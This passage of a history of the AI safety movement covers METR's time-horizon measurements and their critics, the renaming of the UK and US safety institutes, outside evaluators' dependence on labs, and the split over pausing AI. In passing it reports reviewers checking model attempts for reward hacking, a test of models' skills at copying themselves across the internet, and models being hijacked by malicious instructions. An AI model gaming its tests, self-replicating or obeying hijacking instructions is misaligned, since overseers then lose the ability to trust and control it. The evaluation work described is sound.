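The model then attempts every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look through suspicious ones for reward hacking.

Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. With *t* for the length of the task, one can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*β* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

METR chooses *h* and *β* so that the curve fits the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.

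Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 0.6. The curve then gives:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

For an 80% success rate, the horizon here is about 24 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and an AI usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person does. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

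Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly 3.3-fold growth a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

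### How far to trust the number

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were almost too easy to measure the models' abilities. It had warned that measurements above 16 hours on the earlier set were unreliable, partly because the set had few tasks that long. Timing people on tasks that take days is also expensive. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an example of the resulting uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*: METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

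Outside statisticians have since checked the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, objected that METR treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known, although the figure may rest on a couple of attempts and leaves out people who failed. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The trend still holds because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change how fast they grow. It would be less reliable if METR had used better engineers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more of METR's data.

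Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AIs by the same amount. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without that assumption. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's scale counts both as a tenfold gain. Early progress may have looked faster than it was, but this gives little reason to doubt recent progress, since the newest models are far past that range.

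The largest doubt is whether the results apply to work outside the tests. METR's tasks are mostly software, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR has found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. It compares a model with an eight-hour horizon to a new hire or freelancer, who lacks a permanent employee's knowledge of the project. In the November update it added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

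In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, the horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not make these extrapolations, and it had already warned against reading its hours as hours of ordinary work. But people easily read them that way because the unit is so familiar, and they share the chart without the warnings. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

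### From Frontier AI Taskforce to AI Security Institute

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. When he arrived, only one employee had experience of frontier research. Hogarth recruited quickly from the AI safety camp and neighbouring groups. Christiano and Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board, David Krueger and Yarin Gal became research directors, and Barnes's team and Apollo were among the first partners. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park. Its brief ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the possible total loss of human control over AI.

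Peter Kyle, the technology secretary of the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, a change his department called a "reset" (DSIT 2025). Three days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

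Bias was the subject that the renamed UK institute most clearly dropped. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported the government's statement that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The article also listed the institute's new partners, including the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and described a new team that would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. AI Now, a New York institute, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, arguing that frontier models are vulnerable to attack and so endanger national security when armed forces rely on them.

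Loss of control remained part of the AI Security Institute's remit. In his statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle cited Bengio's international report on AI safety and warned that risks might "not just come from malicious actors misusing AI models, but from the models themselves". The institute had therefore dropped a concern of AI ethics but kept the one that had troubled Yudkowsky since 2001. eWeek's headline describes that month's speeches more accurately than the institute's subsequent work.

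Before the change, the institute had released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI with its American counterpart. Afterwards it continued to test models and began funding alignment research, starting with a £15 million fund in July 2025. By then it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI covers hacking, biology and a test of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The test derives directly from the one that Barnes's team gave GPT-4, and the best models' success rate on it rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

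### The American institute and the international network

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week as the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. It was much smaller than the British institute, and Congress allowed it at most $10 million for 2024. Christiano became its head of AI safety that April, after VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign because of his ties to effective altruism. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release.

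Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government and would negotiate voluntary testing agreements. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and oppose burdensome regulation abroad, but none of these tasks concerns models that escape their makers' control.

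Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the rebrand a major shift towards AI's commercial potential, though CAISI would still test for vulnerabilities. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was supposed to hold AI to national security standards without letting those standards limit anyone.

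CAISI's published work supports both readings. It continued the testing agreements, but in September 2025 it also published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that these models lagged behind American ones, were far easier to hijack with malicious instructions, and repeated Chinese government narratives. The hijacking result is an ordinary safety finding, but the choice to focus on a rival country's models was political, and CAISI's predecessor had shown no such interest in which country was ahead.

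Ten governments, counting the European Union, formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The institutes tested the same models in parallel and learned that small differences in how they set up a test could change its result. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the work accurately, and it means that no member has to defend the word "safety" to a sceptical minister.

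### Whether these bodies belong to the camp

METR and Apollo clearly belong to the camp. Their founders came from it, they mainly study whether AI might escape human control, and the camp's donors have paid for much of their work. The case for including the British institute is nearly as strong, judging by its people and methods. Jade Leung came from GovAI. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist for years and now runs Resolution, had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. An employee who moves from METR to the institute may well run similar tests on the same models with colleagues she already knows.

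However, the institute works for ministers. A nonprofit's donors can also change their minds, but a minister answers to voters who mostly care about fraud and hacking. Kyle dropped bias from the institute's brief with a press release, and he or a successor could drop loss of control the same way. Many of the institute's staff now come from intelligence, defence and police work, and they can test whether a model can hack a bank without having any view about superintelligence.

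Both descriptions are accurate, and the renaming gave some evidence about which matters more. The British institute moved towards crime and weapons, but within six months it also set up a fund for alignment research, which would be unexpected if political direction decided everything. Its staff may have persuaded ministers, or ministers may have read Bengio's report and agreed with it. Either way, people with the camp's concerns still had influence there in 2025. The case for such influence at CAISI is much weaker, because under its 2025 mandate it could do everything Lutnick asked without employing anyone who had read Bostrom's work on AI risk.

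### Guests of the companies they test

Evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, time to test them and permission to publish. In April 2025, METR noted that it had had only a relatively short time to test OpenAI's o3. The British and American institutes began with no legal power to demand access to a model. Critics see this dependence as a conflict of interest, even apart from who pays the evaluators, because a tester who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model.

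Evaluators and staff at the companies they test also know one another well. Barnes worked at OpenAI. Cotra spent years at Open Philanthropy under Holden Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic. Mikita Balesni went from Apollo to OpenAI, which later fired him and two colleagues in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR. Defenders answer, correctly, that very few people know how to test a frontier model and that most of them learned at a company or a neighbouring nonprofit, which explains the ties but does not remove the problem.

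Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says that it cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

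Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the state, and the bank cannot remove them. METR works in Anthropic's offices by invitation and depends on that invitation to do this work.

The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the factor might be about two. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want to help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for anyone worried about an AI race, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR added that much of what it saw had several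 plausible interpretations.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But it openly disagreed about an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, which METR thought the models might plausibly already have crossed. A captive evaluator probably would not have published this. Disagreement about the risk itself would be stronger evidence of independence, because that conclusion could lead to a company losing a product. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat a test if the company has removed its details.

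### The promise to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to have a team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

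The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Still, a public promise with a date is easy to check, and Nvidia and SpaceX now have to hire the kind of outsider to whom Anthropic had already given access.

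Whom they hire will matter a great deal, because Anthropic's summary of the pledge allows either auditors or evaluators, and the two do different work. An evaluator like METR tries to find out what a model can do, while an auditor normally checks whether a company has followed a standard. An accountancy or consulting firm can do such checks with far more staff than METR has. Anthropic already uses the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. In early 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, set up the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies what a proper audit of a frontier company would involve but leaves the auditing to others.

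This work is urgent because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. They will write those standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own rules even if those rules allowed it to release a model that METR would have called dangerous.

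## Public campaigning and the split over halting AI, 2023 to 2026

Evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its maker gives them access. The campaigners who became prominent from 2023 want governments to decide whether anyone may build such a model at all. Few people in the AI safety camp had campaigned publicly before. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the camp preferred long blog posts and private meetings, partly because it feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies were racing openly, so there was much less to gain from keeping quiet.

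### The letter and the statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

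The letter did not bind its signatories. Most of them did not run a laboratory, so they were asking other people to stop, and no leading laboratory did. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought its proposal did not go far enough. A week later, he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by governments through international agreement.

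Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found a wording that more people could accept. Its one-sentence statement of May 2023 places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

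The statement names no policy, which is probably why the heads of three frontier companies could sign it. People who wanted to halt AI and people who meant to build it more carefully could both agree with it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more specific statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak signed again, joined by Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but none of the three chief executives signed.

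### MIRI's demand for a halt

MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research in 2023 because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and because it found that people outside the field were more willing to listen than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week.

MIRI wants the major governments to agree to stop all progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from careless or malicious users. If governments will not agree to this yet, MIRI wants them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. It does not want a permanent halt, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save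 humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that government advisers and company leaders lacked technical evidence, which would influence them more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. MIRI has since done some research and some campaigning. Its governance team studies questions such as whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs, and has drafted an international agreement for a halt.

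MIRI's best-known work for the public is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that developers grow AI systems by training them rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can make sure that a system ends up with the goals its makers wanted. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking, but acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect. These statements are also limited evidence, because politicians have little reason to tell a visitor that the book didn't influence them.

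MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with more going to outreach than to research. Its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, short of the $6 million target. Then, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The total of $16.3 million, roughly 60% of it from Moskovitz, would pay for about two years of work.

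His foundation had earlier stopped funding MIRI, and the agreement MIRI wants would prevent Anthropic, in which he has held a large stake, from carrying on its central business. One gift can't settle whether such holdings influence donors, but it counts against the view that the shares alone explain his giving.

### Protests, briefings and people from outside

The new groups chose different ways to apply pressure. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers and street protests. ControlAI, a London nonprofit, concentrates on legislators. Its staff brief them individually and ask them to call publicly for binding rules on the most powerful AI. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so. CAIS does both research and political work, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

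British ministers were under pressure by autumn 2026. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. His reasons were that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Neither obstacle was created to prevent superintelligence, and a government could remove the first by building enough data centres.

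The protests have been small. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest, in London in February 2026. The next month, a few dozen to a couple of hundred people joined the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Soares spoke. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the London protest with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a planned data centre. That comparison is unfair, since signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. Better evidence comes from a randomised survey in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then answered questions about their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100.

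Some campaigners therefore approach the risk of extinction through more familiar worries. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article in TIME. He now wants to recruit people who are worried about their children or about data centres, and calls these concerns "side roads" to the main one. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, comes from left-wing organising and expects protests about jobs and surveillance to draw far bigger crowds than those about extinction. Others became involved because of a personal loss, not because of effective altruism. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the testimony of Matthew and Maria Raine, who told Congress that a chatbot had encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life.

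Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement is a mistake. He argues that a coalition that tries to satisfy everybody will drop extinction, because it is the concern that the fewest members share. A badly run movement could also squander the credibility of the camp's experts and the public's vague support for regulation, which are the camp's two main assets. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever has organised voters will shape the result. The survey supports both positions. If extinction moves so few people, a movement devoted to it will stay small, and one big enough to matter may well focus on other concerns.

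Campaigning about extinction also carries a risk of violence. CAIS hired Sherman to run its public engagement but parted with him little more than two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer points out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have led to few attacks on oil executives, and suggests that political organising may give angry people an alternative to violence.

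### Halt, or build carefully

The disagreement the 2023 statement left open is now the main political division within the camp. Amodei has made the fullest case for continuing to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow down because AI was improving faster than their ability to manage its risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he explained why slowing down should not mean stopping.

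Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also thinks a careful company at the front can improve its rivals, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build it safely.

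He wants a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. No one could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The last part would slow the most advanced development when safeguards fall behind. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day waiting period and delayed its next large training run.

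The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, answered the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supported the first three parts of the law and liked the waiting period, but thought the package far too weak. The group estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days by about two weeks if it lasted throughout. The delayed training run gains only two or three days. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, and the forecasters favour a longer delay. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change Lifland's conclusion, because he thinks getting the risk very low would take many years.

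Many years is much longer than America's lead over China, so Lifland concludes that safety probably requires an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want American companies to resume work as slowly as they could without losing.

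Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei has since said he would support a pause if China joined it and others could verify it. Lifland would pause first and resume if China didn't follow, so much of their disagreement is about who should move first. The rest is about how hard alignment is. Amodei's law might provide enough time if alignment needs only a few extra months of careful work. If it needs a decade, no company's lead is long enough, and a careful leader will face the same danger only slightly later than a careless one.

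A month earlier, a similar dispute had broken out among rationalists over what to do if no global pause comes. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes Astral Codex Ten, attacked the view that safety-minded companies and their employees must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness", whatever their competitors do. He too prefers a global pause, but as a fallback he wants the most safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as possible, then stop together and use their lead to work on alignment. With a joint lead of two months, they would have two months for this work, much like the leader in the 2013 race model. Alexander says that until about 2023 nearly everybody in the camp expected to need such a plan, and that newcomers now mistake it for a trick to speed up AI.

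Most of Alexander's critics shared his fears. One was Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a longtime admirer of Alexander. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argued that the fallback amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build something dangerous before the bad guys can. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

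The most practical reply came from Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, who thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, 2026). In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one definition with every rival. If companies instead promise to pause on condition that others do, each has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the condition holds, and Irving doubts that companies act on such evidence. Under his plan, a company would still lose part of its lead if nobody followed, but the loss would be limited, and the attempt would reveal something about whether rivals mean what they say.

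Amodei partly admits a weakness in the "Race to the Top". He writes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. Since Amodei also says that a company in second place can set a good example, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed.

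People who want to halt AI also have to address the worry that the halt could last too long. Katja Grace, who has long studied AI forecasts, compares this worry to that of someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that a society that badly wants AI will remember to return to it, whereas extinction is permanent. Grace also does not think involving the public is very dangerous. Her comparison assumes that AI poses a serious danger, which someone with a much lower estimate of the risk would dispute.

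### Election money

Both sides now pay for election campaigns. Investors and AI executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules. By spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation.

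Alex Bores, a New York legislator, defended the right of states to pass AI safety laws, which made his run for Congress a contest over AI regulation. Brockman wanted him to lose his primary in June, but *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the OpenAI employees who donated most to politics gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

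In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want an AI law, though the White House may resist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. They have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

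### The September backlash

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Others had left with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) noted that this time important people still at the company agreed in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within days Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman and Musk responded favourably.

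A counterattack followed, which Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to trace in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked METR. All nine lines of attack had existed before Coxon's resignation but rose sharply just after it.

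Johnston traced much of this activity to people with ties to the White House, Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other industry allies. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX". Johnston concluded that the critics were running a well-funded effort to shape opinion, the same thing they accused the safety groups of doing. He conceded that the safety groups are also well funded, and that some of the busiest critics had no known link to the industry.

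Johnston's data are better evidence of who posted heavily than of coordination. He chose the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from the industry. Thousands of annoyed people reacting separately to the same news would also produce a sudden rise. Johnston is also a participant in the dispute. Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* (2025) introduces him as the director of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies, and discusses OpenAI's subpoenas against its nonprofit critics.

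The other side makes a similar argument against the safety groups. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares them to the disinformation experts who advised social media companies on what to remove. It argues that both groups were supposedly neutral specialists with partisan views who used government ties and alarming news coverage to make themselves overseers of a technology. It cites a researcher who moved from one field to the other, and METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets over half its money from the American government.

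Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its claim that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with outside organisations. If the claim is true, voters have some reason to want to know. But it would not make Coxon's warning false, and it is not needed to explain why Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic, said Coxon was right.

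The better question in the backlash is who should have power over AI companies. A law that put evaluators inside every frontier company would give a few private organisations considerable influence, and people who distrust them may fairly ask who chooses them. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, raised a related objection from the opposite political side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he did not think the company winning that race, which was Amodei's own, should set the speed.

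### A research field or a political side

"AI safety" now names both a research field and a political side, and the two have different members. A professor who makes robots more reliable in the rain belongs to the field and may have no opinion about an AI treaty. The Raines, who have never published a paper, belong to the political side, at least on the protection of children. That side crosses party lines and includes both Sanders and Bannon. Its members agree on a minimum of outside testing and access for evaluators, but disagree about whether companies should be building the systems being tested.

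Some people who fear extinction from AI regret having shared the name "AI safety". According to *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, they called themselves AI safety advocates first, and people with smaller concerns then took over the label. David Krueger says they broadened it themselves. Either way, they no longer control what the public takes it to mean.

Researchers can't easily stay out of the politics. Legislators may use a METR researcher's measurements of time horizons to argue for halting AI, and Foundation for Freedom Online has already cited support for open borders by METR's chief executive as a reason to distrust the organization.

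## Attempts to define and measure the camp, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, academics began trying to define the AI safety camp and work out how distinct it is from AI ethics. Their answers differ a great deal, largely because some started with LessWrong and career advisers and found a close-knit community, while others started with a database of journal articles and found a branch of engineering.

### One community with its own way of producing knowledge

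In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the community's own institutions. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, lists the four activities they studied: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

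The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student. She reads *Superintelligence* with a student group, follows debates about AI on forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends her free time on safety papers posted to the same forums. Her career advice and her reading come from the same people, so she may rarely meet anyone who questions their shared assumptions.

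Insiders describe themselves in similar terms. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as growing, shaping or improving AI safety "as an intellectual community". The academic term is not an insult. In ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, a researcher uses the same theory to help policymakers decide when to defer to experts. The same researcher argues that we should assume the people worried about superintelligence are broadly correct.

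The political scientist Peter Haas, who made the term familiar in 1992, used a stricter definition than Ahmed and her colleagues did, requiring members to share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. The camp comes closest to meeting the requirement on values. Christiano and Yudkowsky feared the same disaster but disagreed about what experiments on today's models can prove, so they did not share a standard of evidence. The camp has no common policy aim, since some members want to halt AI development and others work for the companies doing it. The looser definition used by Ahmed and her colleagues fits the camp better, provided that "methods" includes habits such as posting on forums and putting probabilities on forecasts.

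Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately did not study parallel communities in depth, so they can't tell whether the camp is more inward-looking than string theorists or the people who meet at FAccT. Their study is also limited because forums and career advice attract the camp's most committed members, and a researcher like Yarin Gal would hardly appear there.

### Seven ideologies under one label

The same issue of the online journal *First Monday* carried a much more hostile account by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They had coined the label TESCREAL in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome people's present physical and mental limits, and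 extropians were especially optimistic transhumanists. Singularitarians hope to bring about superintelligent machines, and cosmists expect humans and machines to spread through space.

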